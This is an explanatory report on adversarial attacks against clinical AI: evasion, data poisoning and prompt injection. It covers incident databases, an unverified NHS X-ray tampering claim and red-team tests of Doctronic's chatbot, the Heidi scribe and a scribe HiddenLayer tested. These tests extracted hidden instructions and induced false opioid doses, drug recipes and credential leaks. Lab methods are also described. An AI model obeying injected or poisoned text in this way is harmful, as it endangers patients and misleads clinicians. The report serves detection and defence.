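# Adversarial attacks on clinical AI in practice: why few cases are documented and what that says about detection

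## What counts as an adversarial attack on clinical AI?

Clinical AI is software built on machine learning that informs diagnosis, treatment, triage, prescribing, clinical notes or payment for care. Such software learns its rules from examples, such as thousands of X-rays that radiologists have labelled, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of the system's inputs, training data or instructions, meant to make it produce a wrong or harmful output. Researchers have shown since at least 2019 that medical models are vulnerable to these attacks, but there are almost no publicly confirmed cases of malicious attacks on systems in clinical use.

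### What clinical AI does and how widely hospitals use it

Most of the clinical AI that regulators have authorised reads medical images. In England, for example, software examines chest X-rays alongside the radiologist. According to the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, half of England's NHS trusts (the bodies that run its hospitals) already have these tools, and the government plans to spend £20 million to bring them to every trust by 2029. The NHS performs more than 7 million chest X-rays a year. The government credits the software with a faster diagnosis or all-clear for over 4 million patients. Because the government funds the programme, it is probably safer to treat that figure as the number of patients the software reached than the number it helped.

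Other systems produce a risk score. TriVerity, a blood test that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2025, measures genes that respond to infection. An algorithm turns the pattern into a result that helps emergency staff triage patients with suspected sepsis, according to BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine*. Note-taking tools, often called ambient scribes, record a consultation and draft the clinical note for the doctor to check and sign. Chatbots deal with patients directly. The FDA gave one from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The designation gives a product priority in review but does not permit its sale.

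The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices is the nearest thing to a census of clinical AI. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) records an update to the list on 4 September 2026, and *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the advisory firm IntuitionLabs, counts 1,614 entries in that version. Of these, 335 have decisions dated 2025 and 235 have decisions dated 2024. In the study behind GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), radiology accounts for 1,094 of the 1,430 records up to December 2025, or about three-quarters.

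The list is a poor measure of use. It counts authorisations, so it may include devices that no hospital uses. It also omits much of the software in daily use, because US law excludes several kinds of program from the definition of a device. According to the Congressional Research Service, these include software for administrative support, software for electronic patient records, and decision support whose reasoning a clinician can independently review. An AI scribe used in thousands of consultations, or a program that helps an insurer sort claims, can therefore be missing from the list.

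The gap is widest for generative AI, which produces text or images in response to open-ended requests. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative devices. Prompt injection, one of the main types of attack, works on these systems, so the official count is almost no help in estimating how many systems it could target.

### Evasion, data poisoning and prompt injection

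Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small tumour. The model converts the pixels into a score and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. An attacker who has the model's internals can calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker lowers the score, then change all the pixels slightly to lower it. Together, these changes push the score under the threshold, and the software reports a clear scan. Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025) warn in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* that the altered image may look unchanged even to a radiologist. The attack is harder without the model's internals, but the attacker can submit many variants and track how the output changes, or build a substitute model and hope that an image that fools the substitute also fools the real one.

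An attacker needs access to the image. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) lists three methods: changing the data before the model reads it, compromising the systems that process images, or modifying files as they travel between systems. For images from a hospital scanner, all three generally require access to the hospital's network. Remote care is easier to attack because a patient who photographs his own skin lesion has the image before anyone else does.

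Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that it later makes errors the attacker chose. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* gives a hypothetical case in which an insider adds about 250 doctored images to a training set of a million, or 0.025% of it, during routine data contributions. The trained model then misses early lung cancers more often in certain demographic groups. Some poisoning creates a backdoor, which makes the model err only when an image contains a particular mark. To use a backdoor, the attacker needs access to both the training data and the image that will carry the mark, whereas other poisoning requires access only to the training data, possibly years before the harm.

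Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it follows them instead of its operator's. The model receives its operator's instructions and the document it is working on as one run of text, and nothing in that format reliably separates the two. For example, a referral letter could contain, in white type on a white page, an instruction to leave the patient's penicillin allergy out of any summary. The instruction would be invisible to a doctor who opened the letter, and if the model followed it, a doctor who read only the summary would not learn of the allergy.

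The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists prompt manipulation among the risks to deployed systems, along with compromise of the reference documents that some models look up before answering. Tampering with such a source would spread further than a doctored letter, because a false dose in a shared guideline could reach every clinician whose question led the model to that page. Prompt injection is also much easier than evasion, since the attacker needs only ordinary sentences and a place to put them, with no mathematics or copy of the model.

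### Who could carry out an attack

The access an attacker starts with depends mostly on his position. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) sort possible attackers on that basis in *SoK*, a survey of security research on health-care AI. Prompt injection fits their scheme without much trouble.

| Attacker | Usual access | Attacks within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Own photographs, readings, messages and documents | Evasion and prompt injection through material the patient sends in |
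| Clinician or other insider | Can query the model and change what it reads; sometimes contributes training data | Evasion, prompt injection, and poisoning where the hospital supplies training data |
| Supplier | Training data, and in some cases the model itself | Poisoning, or direct changes to the model |
| Insurer or other third party | Little of its own | Mostly whatever a partner with better access can do |
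| Outside criminal | None at first, then whatever a break-in yields | Prompt injection through outside documents; evasion or poisoning after a break-in |

Suppliers have the deepest access and are suspected least. Chang and colleagues note that researchers usually treat them as "honest-but-curious", meaning they run the model faithfully but might look at the data. Researchers make this assumption for convenience, and it covers a large and scattered group. GigHz reports that 740 companies are behind the devices on the FDA's list, and 502 of them have only one device there. A dishonest employee or an intruder at any of these companies could affect every hospital that runs its product.

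Outside criminals have to break into a hospital's systems before they can attack its AI. This is often possible because many hospitals still run outdated versions of Windows, and the archives that store and distribute scans have known weaknesses. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) takes 679 software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, identifies the techniques they used, and matches these to published techniques for attacking AI. It concludes that the methods used in a decade of ordinary hospital break-ins can also be used to reach clinical AI. This is a threat model, so it shows that such attacks are possible but doesn't address whether any have happened.

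### What is not an adversarial attack

Clinical AI often goes wrong with no attacker involved. The most common cause is ordinary model error, which can look very strange. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* (Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat, 2021) describes a pneumonia model trained on X-rays from two hospitals. Pneumonia was more common at one of them, and the model had learned to use that difference instead of the relevant features of the lungs. A model like this may fail badly at a new hospital even though nobody intended it to.

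Drift is a change in a model's performance caused by changes in patients, equipment or practice. Kulkarni and colleagues call it model decay and divide it by cause. The patients may change, such as by growing older on average. The disease may become more or less common, as in an epidemic. Or the link between patients and disease may shift, as when radiologists revise which shadows they count as a sign of illness. Drift can be sudden as well as gradual, so an abrupt drop in accuracy does not by itself indicate tampering.

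Security researchers distinguish adversarial attacks from data theft and ransomware by what each damages, though all three are deliberate and news reports often group them together. Stealing patient data breaches confidentiality, and ransomware, which locks a hospital's computers until it pays, destroys availability. An adversarial attack damages integrity, which means the system keeps running but gives wrong answers. A hospital whose X-ray software has been secretly altered therefore has nothing to prompt it to read the films by hand, as it would if the software stopped working.

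The definition has borderline cases. Some privacy attacks use the model itself, for instance by working out from its answers whether a certain person's record was in the training data. These fall outside the definition because the answers remain correct. Chang and colleagues class poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy across the board as an attack on availability, but it falls inside the definition because the attacker intends the outputs to be wrong. A ransomware gang that also altered scans would have carried out both a conventional cyberattack and an adversarial one.

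### Grades of evidence and the recording chain

Reports of attacks on clinical AI vary widely in the conclusions they can support. Laboratory demonstrations, which are attacks on a research copy of a model or in a simulated clinic, support the least. They show that a weakness exists, but often under conditions that favor the attacker. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025), a study of skin lesion detection, mostly gave its simulated attacker full knowledge of the model, but acknowledges that real attackers often face more constraints.

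A live-product test is an attack by security researchers on a product in real use, without intent to harm. It is stronger evidence because the weakness exists despite any safeguards the vendor added, but it does not show that anyone has exploited the weakness maliciously. An unverified claim is a reported attack that no named organisation or independent source has confirmed, such as a vendor's story about an unnamed client. Some of these claims may well be true, but there is no way to check them. A confirmed attack is a malicious manipulation of clinical AI in use that the affected organisation, a regulator, a court or an independent investigator has acknowledged.

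A successful attack becomes a confirmed one only if someone notices that an output was wrong, recognises that somebody caused the error deliberately, and reports it, and someone then publishes the report. These steps form the recording chain, and the chance that a successful attack passes all of them is the recording probability, *q*. Failing any step keeps the attack off the record, so *q* cannot be higher than the chance of passing the step it is least likely to pass.

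Noticing an error in a model's output requires ground truth, the correct answer for a case, to check it against. A biopsy provides this, but for many scans the only available answer is another radiologist's opinion. Kulkarni and colleagues cite work on chest X-rays in which consensus among radiologists was 41.8% after their first independent readings and reached 96.8% only after they adjudicated their differences. Few hospitals are likely to adjudicate readings routinely. ECRI (2026), a non-profit that tests medical equipment and has a new FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in use, says hospitals report no consistent way to know whether their AI tools work as intended.

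Trials rarely provide a baseline. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 cleared devices to a registered prospective trial. With chatbots, the patient is the first person in a position to notice a problem. An FDA discussion paper, summarised in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, suggests that patients may be less able than professionals to judge whether an answer is reliable.

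Intent is also hard to recognise. In the hypothetical lung-cancer case, the pattern of missed tumours resembles health disparities that doctors already know about, so it raises no immediate alarm, and a retrospective review finds the problem only years later. Even if the hospital had spotted the pattern sooner, it could reasonably have blamed unrepresentative training data.

Laboratory demonstrations are plentiful but unevenly spread across topics. Chang and colleagues collected 101 articles from security and AI venues over ten years. Of the studies they surveyed, 43.8% covered evasion and 41.1% covered image-based diagnosis, while about 2% dealt with predicting disease risk. Confirmed attacks in practice are almost absent. People may seldom attempt them, leaving almost nothing to detect or report. Attacks may also succeed and be mistaken for error or drift, or hospitals and suppliers may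 recognise them and not disclose them. The lack of confirmed cases is consistent with any combination of these explanations, and the combination may differ by type of attack. Altering an X-ray usually requires access to the hospital's network, whereas someone can doctor a referral letter with a word processor.

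## Has clinical AI in use ever been attacked?

Searches in late 2026 found no confirmed attack on clinical AI. They did find one detailed but unverified claim about an NHS hospital, and three tests in which security firms manipulated products that patients or clinicians were using. In two further cases outside the laboratory, people manipulated general-purpose chatbots and assistants rather than clinical products.

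For years, experts have described attacks on clinical AI as a future threat. In 2019, researchers from Harvard and MIT published an article in *Science* on how attackers could exploit medical AI. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019), whose members co-wrote the article, said in its announcement that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". Seven years later, Karolinska Institutet (2026) said that a paper on data poisoning, which describes its scenarios as hypothetical, aimed to strengthen safeguards "before real incidents occur".

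### What the incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of harm involving AI, and each entry is based on published reports. The first 21 incidents on its *Patients* page, in a copy from 25 November 2026, include no malicious manipulation of clinical AI. Eight concern alleged errors, malfunctions or delays in care, six concern privacy or consent, and four concern insurance decisions. The other three concern bias in X-ray software, search results for abortion services, and a company's claims about its product's accuracy.

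At least two of the eight alleged errors would be hard to tell from an attack. In one, a sepsis alert reportedly led staff towards giving a dialysis patient possibly inappropriate intravenous fluids, until a clinician intervened. In the other, an AI scribe reportedly added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's record. Nothing suggests that an attacker caused either error, but the entries would probably look the same if one had and nobody had discovered it.

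Attackers appear elsewhere in the AI Incident Database, but they use AI as a tool rather than as a target. An entry from May 2026 reports that someone used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to compromise at least 15 health-care organisations in Argentina and steal medical records. This is data theft, not an adversarial attack, but it shows that intruders can get the network access they would need to alter a hospital's scans.

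Three web searches on 4 December 2026 also found no relevant incident in the database. The search terms were "medical AI adversarial manipulation incident hospital", "Doctronic prescription chatbot Mindgard incident" and "bixonimania fabricated disease chatbots incident". The last two refer to well-publicised cases described below. A web search can miss an existing entry, but if these two cases are absent, the database lacks even some cases that the press has covered.

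The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories about AI and uses AI to summarise and classify them. The OECD calls a case an "incident" if AI has led to harm and a "hazard" if AI could plausibly do so. Five entries, dated between May 2025 and July 2026, concern either attacks on medical AI or products that researchers have attacked, but none describes a malicious attack on a clinical system.

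The monitor can only include what journalists have written about, and its summaries leave things out. The summary in the OECD's *AI Prescription Refill Program Sparks Safety Concerns in Utah* (2026) covers doctors' worries about patient safety, drug interactions and oversight, but omits that a security firm had already manipulated a chatbot made by the company that runs the program. Someone searching the summaries for attacks could therefore miss the one entry that leads to a real test.

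MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems and case studies of their use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives a total of 33 case studies in the September 2025 version, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 42 after the November update. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* lists another release in May 2026. These totals do not show how many cases involve medicine.

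The case studies also can't be used to count malicious attacks. MITRE grades the techniques in the catalogue by the evidence for them, and the grade "feasible" covers those that have worked only in research, although CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems. The catalogue also relies partly on contributions. MITRE (2026) thanks a group of companies including HCA Healthcare, a large US hospital operator, and describes new procedures that make it easier to propose a case study. A hospital that wanted to keep an attack quiet would have no reason to propose one.

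All three collections therefore draw mostly on publication, the last step of the recording chain. Adverse-event reports, which manufacturers and hospitals send to device regulators, could in principle contain cases that never reached the press.

### The claimed attack on an NHS trust

The most detailed account of a malicious attack is *Incident Report*, published on the website AI Security Wire. It describes the manipulation of chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the East of England. The report labels the incident "Confirmed" and dates the confirmation to May 2026, but does not name the trust, the software vendor or its own author.

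According to this description, an intruder took over an account belonging to the software that copies X-rays from the hospital's archive to the AI system. Over about six weeks, the intruder added the same faint pattern to between 340 and 400 X-rays on their way to the AI. The pattern changed each pixel's brightness by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255, too little for a person to see. It was meant to make the AI report a clear scan when the X-ray showed signs of disease.

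In the fourth week, the vendor's monitoring detected an unusual spread in the software's confidence scores. About two weeks later, the vendor told the trust, which switched the system off and notified NHS England, the medical device regulator (the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, MHRA) and the data protection regulator (the Information Commissioner's Office, ICO). According to the account, radiologists had also reviewed the cases, so the effect on patients was probably limited.

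Much of this is technically plausible. Researchers have known for years that a single pattern can fool a model on many different images. Altering images in transit is also a recognised evasion route, and it would leave the archived originals untouched. The trust could then have proved the attack quite easily by subtracting each original from the copy the AI received and showing that the same pattern remained.

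Some details of the account conflict. The pattern was reportedly designed to produce high-confidence negative results, which would push the scores of diseased scans close to 0. Yet the vendor supposedly noticed the attack because scores that are normally near 0 or 1 had moved to the middle of the range. A partly successful attack might have this effect, but the account describes systematic misclassification and does not mention a partial failure.

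To reassure patients, a note near the top states that a radiologist reviewed every case the system flagged. That would offer little reassurance, because the attack was meant to stop the system from flagging cases. A later passage states that the trust's protocol requires a radiologist to review all cases, which would be a safeguard. The account also gives no motive and does not explain how the intruder obtained the model, or a good enough substitute, to work out the pattern.

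These problems do not show that the story is false, because someone writing about a real event in a hurry or from second-hand information could have made the same mistakes.

More importantly, a general web search on 4 December 2026 found nothing else about the incident from a trust, a regulator or a news outlet. One search is limited evidence, since it could miss a short notice on a regulator's website. But the attack would be the first of its kind on public record, and it would be surprising if neither the health press nor the security press had reported it in the following six months.

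The website's other incident reports also give some reason for doubt. AI Security Wire describes incidents at a UK insurer, a UK law firm and a wealth management company without naming them. Security companies often agree to keep a victim's name private, but a set of invented teaching examples would also have unnamed victims. The intrusion at the law firm lasted six weeks, as did the one at the NHS trust. The NHS report is not among the eight posts in the site's AI Security Wire feed, which are dated 14 to 22 May 2026, but a feed may not include everything a site has published.

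The account therefore counts as an unverified claim, whatever its label. A statement from the trust, NHS England, the MHRA or the ICO would be enough to confirm the attack, and according to the account, the trust will release a full report once the investigations end. The account also cites an "AI Assurance Framework", which it attributes to NHS England and dates to 2025. Finding that document would not confirm the attack, because an invented story can cite a real document.

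If the claim proved true, it would be useful evidence about detection as well as attacks. According to the account, software monitoring the model's scores raised the alarm after four weeks. The radiologists who saw the same patients' X-rays noticed nothing, presumably because their copies were unaltered and they had no reason to question the AI's results.

### How experiments and scenarios become incidents

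The public record also includes apparent attacks that never happened as described. One example began with a laboratory study in South Korea, in which researchers tested medical chatbots against prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and in some cases the chatbots recommended drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy.

The OECD's *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026) classifies this experiment as an "AI Incident", the category for harm that has occurred. The explanation, which an AI system wrote, is that the researchers had demonstrated the harm, so it was no longer hypothetical. The entry lists physical injury as the type of harm. The OECD's monitor has not classified such findings consistently. The OECD's *LLM Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare Spotlighted* (2025), about a report on similar weaknesses in radiology,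 classifies those weaknesses as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm.

PointGuard AI, a company that sells AI security software, then wrote about the OECD's entry. Its *Prescription for Trouble* calls the experiment a "security breach" and describes "attackers" writing the malicious prompts. It acknowledges that no injury to a patient was confirmed, but gives the event a severity score of 6.1 out of 10. One component of the score is meant to reflect whether attackers are exploiting a weakness or researchers have only demonstrated it in a laboratory, and the experiment is rated 7.5 out of 10 on it.

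This could have happened without anyone lying. The monitor applied a loose definition of harm, and the company used the usual language of its trade, which describes weaknesses in terms of attackers and gives events severity scores. As a result, someone searching for breaches of medical AI would find an official-looking entry and a second article that seems to corroborate it, although both come from the same experiment. The AI Incident Database also holds a press report of what appears to be this study.

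Imaginary attacks can cause the same confusion. In AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note*, Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno describes a new kind of ransomware that corrupts data instead of locking it. Writing as the attacker, he says, "I have injected a small percentage of corrupt data into your system," then offers to sell the hospital a list of the records it can trust. The article makes clear that he is describing a future attack, but a reader who saw only the headline and the quotation could easily take it for news.

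For these reasons, a count of search results or database entries could overstate the number of attacks, even though databases miss attacks that were never made public. It is safer to trace each report back to whoever observed the event and ask what they saw.

### Doctronic and the Utah prescription pilot

The best-documented test of a product in use involves Doctronic, a US company that runs an online clinic and a public medical chatbot. Around the start of 2026, Utah became the first US state to let AI renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions, in a pilot using Doctronic's system. In January, Mindgard, a London security company that sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI, attacked the public chatbot.

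Mindgard's researchers got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, then fed it fake announcements from health authorities, which it accepted as true. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, the chatbot then gave the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the typical level for most adults. It also accepted a false claim that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines, and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, told Axios that these were among the easiest targets he had ever broken.

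Most of these changes affected only the researchers' own session, so other patients using the chatbot at the same time would have received normal answers. But SC Media reports that a change could last longer, because the researchers showed that the false dose could end up in a clinical note that the chatbot writes for a clinician to approve. The clinician would see a normal-looking document, with no sign that the patient had manipulated the chatbot.

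Mindgard told Doctronic's support team about the problem on 23 January and received an automated message on 25 January saying the issue was resolved. On 27 January it wrote again to say that the flaws were still there and that it planned to go public. Doctronic's support system closed the ticket a second time on 29 January. When the story came out in March, the researchers said the flaws were still there. This timeline comes from Mindgard. In its statement to Axios, Doctronic welcomed "responsible disclosure" in general terms but did not explain what happened to the ticket.

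Although no malicious attack took place, the episode suggests how hard it can be to get an attack recorded. Mindgard knew that the outputs were wrong and deliberately caused, because it had caused them itself. It reported this to the right company twice and, by its account, made no progress through the support desk. A patient or doctor who only suspected a problem would have had a weaker case through the same channel.

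Doctronic mainly replied that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told MedCity News (*The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*) that the Utah version takes medications from the patient's records, checks doses against outside databases, and can only renew a clinician's existing prescription at the same dose. Outside Utah, a licensed physician reviews every prescription. Pavelle accepted that a chatbot can be led to produce unsafe text, but argued that the text does not authorise anything.

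Utah's documents support part of this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the system may renew about 190 drugs, excluding controlled substances such as OxyContin. In the first phase of the pilot, a physician must review every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The office approved the pilot, so it is not neutral, but these are specific conditions in an official agreement.

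This is a convincing answer to the OxyContin result, the most alarming output in Mindgard's report. Even if a patient got the Utah system to agree to a triple dose, that would not change what the pharmacy dispensed, so this output is probably the least relevant to the pilot.

It is a less complete answer to whether anyone could manipulate the pilot. Physician review, the strongest safeguard, shrinks as the pilot goes on. According to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), an opinion article critical of the state's role, physicians review only 5% to 10% of renewals in the third phase. An attacker could also succeed without asking for OxyContin, by getting the system to renew a drug on the list when it should have sent the case to a doctor.

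The state's memorandum shows where this could cause harm. It recommends that before renewing certain drugs that prevent blood clots, the system should ask about bleeding and other warning signs, and pass the case to a physician if the patient reports any. Someone who could manipulate the conversation might be able to get past these questions. A patient could also get past them by lying, which requires no technical skill, so manipulation would add to the danger mainly if it came from someone other than the patient.

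Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot, not the system used in the Utah pilot. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News that Mindgard could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed. The case is a fairly strong example of a live-product test because Doctronic is named and does not dispute that its chatbot produced the text, but it provides no direct evidence about the pilot.

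### Two tests of AI scribes

Mindgard also tested Heidi, an Australian AI scribe. Green's *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* reports that New Zealand's public health service has made Heidi available in emergency departments, where 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff use it. The researchers got Heidi to rewrite the instructions that limit what it may do. It then offered diagnostic advice, which a scribe is not supposed to give, along with a recipe for methamphetamine and a guide for doctors on stealing a patient's identity.

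Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, replied that the company had found and fixed the problem before Mindgard got in touch. He called the post an overclaim and argued that nothing could have happened to users, because a person would have to deliberately manipulate the scribe in their own session and then choose to act on the result. Health New Zealand said the issue was minor, was confined to the test session and had put no patient information at risk. Australian media reported that the country's medical device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, was reviewing the product.

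Welsh's argument is sound but limited. A doctor doesn't need a scribe to find a recipe for methamphetamine or to type false information into a note. Mindgard's more realistic worry was that well-meaning doctors might ask the scribe for a diagnosis because their hospital had approved the scribe for use, which would be misuse of the product but not an attack.

The argument fails if the malicious instructions come from someone else, in a document that the doctor has no reason to distrust. HiddenLayer, another company that sells AI security software, reports such a case in *The Silent Global Breach* (2026). In autumn 2025, one of the company's researchers went to a medical appointment and noticed that the doctor was using an AI scribe. HiddenLayer does not name the product, but writes that it was used in several countries and documented encounters for more than two million patients a week.

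HiddenLayer says its team found within two hours that hidden text in an imported medical record could take control of the scribe's model and make it exploit a flaw in the software that produced the scribe's PDF files. The flaw exposed passwords and keys for the vendor's cloud services, connections to major patient-record systems, and two weeks of transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The vendor advertised compliance with several privacy and security standards, but HiddenLayer claims that none of them requires protection against prompt injection.

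HiddenLayer describes only its own researchers as having found a way in, although the article's title uses the word "breach". The article mixes what the team discovered with what "attackers" could do, so it is hard to tell how much of the data the team actually retrieved. It includes no reply from the vendor and no indication of whether the vendor has fixed the flaw. It ends by inviting the reader to book a demonstration of HiddenLayer's product.

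The harm HiddenLayer's report describes is also mostly data theft. Taking over the model with hidden text is an adversarial attack, but HiddenLayer used it as a first step towards the vendor's passwords and does not report any attempt to change a clinical note. An attacker with that much control could presumably have altered notes too, but that is an inference, and testing it would have shown more about patient safety than a list of exposed keys does.

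The Heidi case is a live-product test with a named product and an acknowledgement from its maker. HiddenLayer's case is also a live-product test if its account is accurate, but the only evidence is HiddenLayer's word, and nobody outside the company can identify the product to repeat the test. HiddenLayer's scenario is the more worrying of the two because the doctor follows normal procedure and the patient may know nothing about the attack, whereas in the Heidi test, as in the Doctronic test, the person at the keyboard was the attacker.

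Both companies profit from concern about AI security, which is a good reason to be skeptical of words such as "breach" and to ask what a real user would have experienced. That interest is a weaker reason to doubt the underlying results, at least in the two cases where the maker has responded. Welsh argued that if researchers overstate their findings, vendors become less willing to deal with them openly and "the public loses its ability to distinguish real incidents from noise".

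### Two borderline cases

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies, some in health, had been planting instructions in the memory that AI assistants keep between conversations. This is a form of prompt injection, and it was done outside research. An assistant that has stored such an instruction could later favour a company's products or advice, and the user would have no obvious way of knowing why.

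This is the closest case on record to a confirmed attack, because a named organisation reported that outsiders had deliberately manipulated AI assistants for their own benefit. It falls short because the assistants were general-purpose, and because the aim was to get a company recommended rather than to cause a missed tumour. Commercial manipulation can still affect care. The records company Practice Fusion, for example, took a drug maker's money to shape the alerts that doctors saw. If a clinic used an assistant with such an instruction in its memory to help choose treatments, the case would probably meet the definition.

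The other borderline case was an experiment in which researchers at Gothenburg University in Sweden invented a disease called bixonimania. Two blog posts about it appeared on 15 March 2024, followed by two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) on 26 April and 6 May, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026). As clues for readers, the researchers gave the papers a made-up lead author and thanked a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" in the acknowledgements.

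ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all repeated false information about bixonimania, a disease that a researcher made up to test AI, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that people who asked chatbots about sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time might have been told they had bixonimania.

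The chatbots could have picked up the papers from their training data, which would make the experiment a small case of data poisoning, or from a web search while answering a question, which would be closer to tampering with a reference document. Either way, the researchers needed only a website that would accept their posts, not access to the chatbots or to any hospital.

The experiment counts as a test of live products, although they were general-purpose chatbots. In the Doctronic and Heidi tests, Mindgard's false information stayed mostly within its own sessions, but in this experiment anyone who described the right symptoms to one of the chatbots could have received the false diagnosis. The OECD's entry dates from April 2026, about two years after the first blog posts.

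## How easily is medical AI fooled in experiments, and do clinicians notice?

Researchers who can alter a medical model's input can usually make it fail, often more than nine times in ten. There is less evidence on whether clinicians would notice. Most experiments include no clinicians, and some of those that do ask radiologists to look for fakes, which is not part of their normal work.

### Three image classifiers in 2018

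In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues attacked three models they had trained on public images. One detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. All three used ResNet-50, a standard network design.

Their main method, projected gradient descent, is the evasion technique of making each pixel slightly lighter or darker, repeated 20 times. Each step is

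x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + ε · sign(∇L)]

where x(t) is the image after t steps, L is the model's error, and sign(∇L) gives the harmful direction for each pixel. Π pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. The researchers set ε at 0.02, which is 2% of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

They ran the attack with access to the model's internals (white-box) and without it (black-box). In the black-box version, they used a separately trained model of the same design as a stand-in for the target. They also made adversarial patches, which are visible, sticker-like images that work on any picture. The table shows how often the models were right.

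| Images | Unaltered | White-box pixel changes | Black-box pixel changes | Black-box patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% | 3.9% |
| Chest X-ray | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% | 9.7% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% | 1.4% |

The models' average confidence in their wrong answers was also high, at 100% on the white-box images and above 90% on the black-box ones, so a hospital that double-checked only low-confidence results would have missed nearly all of these errors. Patches cut from ordinary medical images caused far fewer errors, which shows that the adversarial patches did more than cover part of the picture. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a dishonest eye doctor could attach such a patch to his camera lens without access to the hospital's computers.

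The black-box results probably overstate the attack's success a little, because the attacker had guessed the model's design correctly. The researchers say the design is easy to guess because most medical image models start from one of a few public designs. No doctor looked at the images, so the claim that the pixel changes were invisible is the researchers' own judgement.

Later work still usually assumed white-box access, including most of the attacks from 2018 to 2023 tabulated in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023).

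### Radiologists looking for fake mammograms

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) changed the anatomy in the image instead of adding faint noise. They trained a breast-cancer model on mammograms from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), a program that learns to produce realistic images, to insert cancerous tissue into healthy mammograms and remove it from diseased ones. An attacker would need mammograms to train the GAN, possibly from another hospital, and a way to replace images before they reach the model.

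The model correctly classified 363 of the 438 real test images. When the researchers showed it the fake versions of those 363, it changed its answer on 251 (69.1%). Removing cancer fooled the model much more often than adding it. The model changed its answer on 42 of the 44 images with cancer removed, but on only 209 of the 319 with cancer added.

"Fooled" has a different meaning here than in the 2018 experiment. If the GAN erases a tumour completely, a model that reports no cancer has read the image correctly, and a radiologist reading it would presumably miss the cancer too.

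The model was also fairly weak without any tampering, missing the cancer in 30 of the 74 real images that contained one. A hospital using a model like this would expect some missed cancers, so it would find it hard to pick out a few more caused by tampering.

Five breast-imaging radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them fake, and labelled each one real, not real or unsure. The researchers did not ask for a diagnosis. Afterwards the radiologists studied 100 pairs of real and fake images with the differences marked, and repeated the test on new images.

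| Radiologist's experience | Real images accepted as real | Fakes caught | Fakes caught after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 94% | 29% | 30% |
| 13 years | 65% | 51% | 65% |
| 12 years | 100% | 35% | 51% |
| 7 years | 94% | 71% | 70% |
| Under 1 year | 61% | 44% | 27% |

The radiologists caught 29% to 71% of the fake images. The press release from UPMC (2021), the hospital system involved, wrongly gives that range as their accuracy in telling real images from fake ones. Their accuracy across real and fake images together was 53% to 82% before training, and guessing would have given about 50%.

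Training helped two of the radiologists catch more fakes but made the least experienced one worse. Average accuracy across all images stayed at about 64%. The researchers still think better training could work, and they may be right.

Suspicion also led some radiologists to reject real images. In an earlier round, all 100 images were real, but the radiologists did not know this, and three of the five accepted only 53% to 60% of them.

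The test was harder than clinical work in some ways, because the radiologists saw images at reduced resolution and without the patient's history or earlier scans. In a clinic, they might notice a fake that contradicted last year's mammogram. But the radiologists knew from the question that some images might be fake, which made the test easier in the way that matters most for detection.

### Radiologists who had no warning

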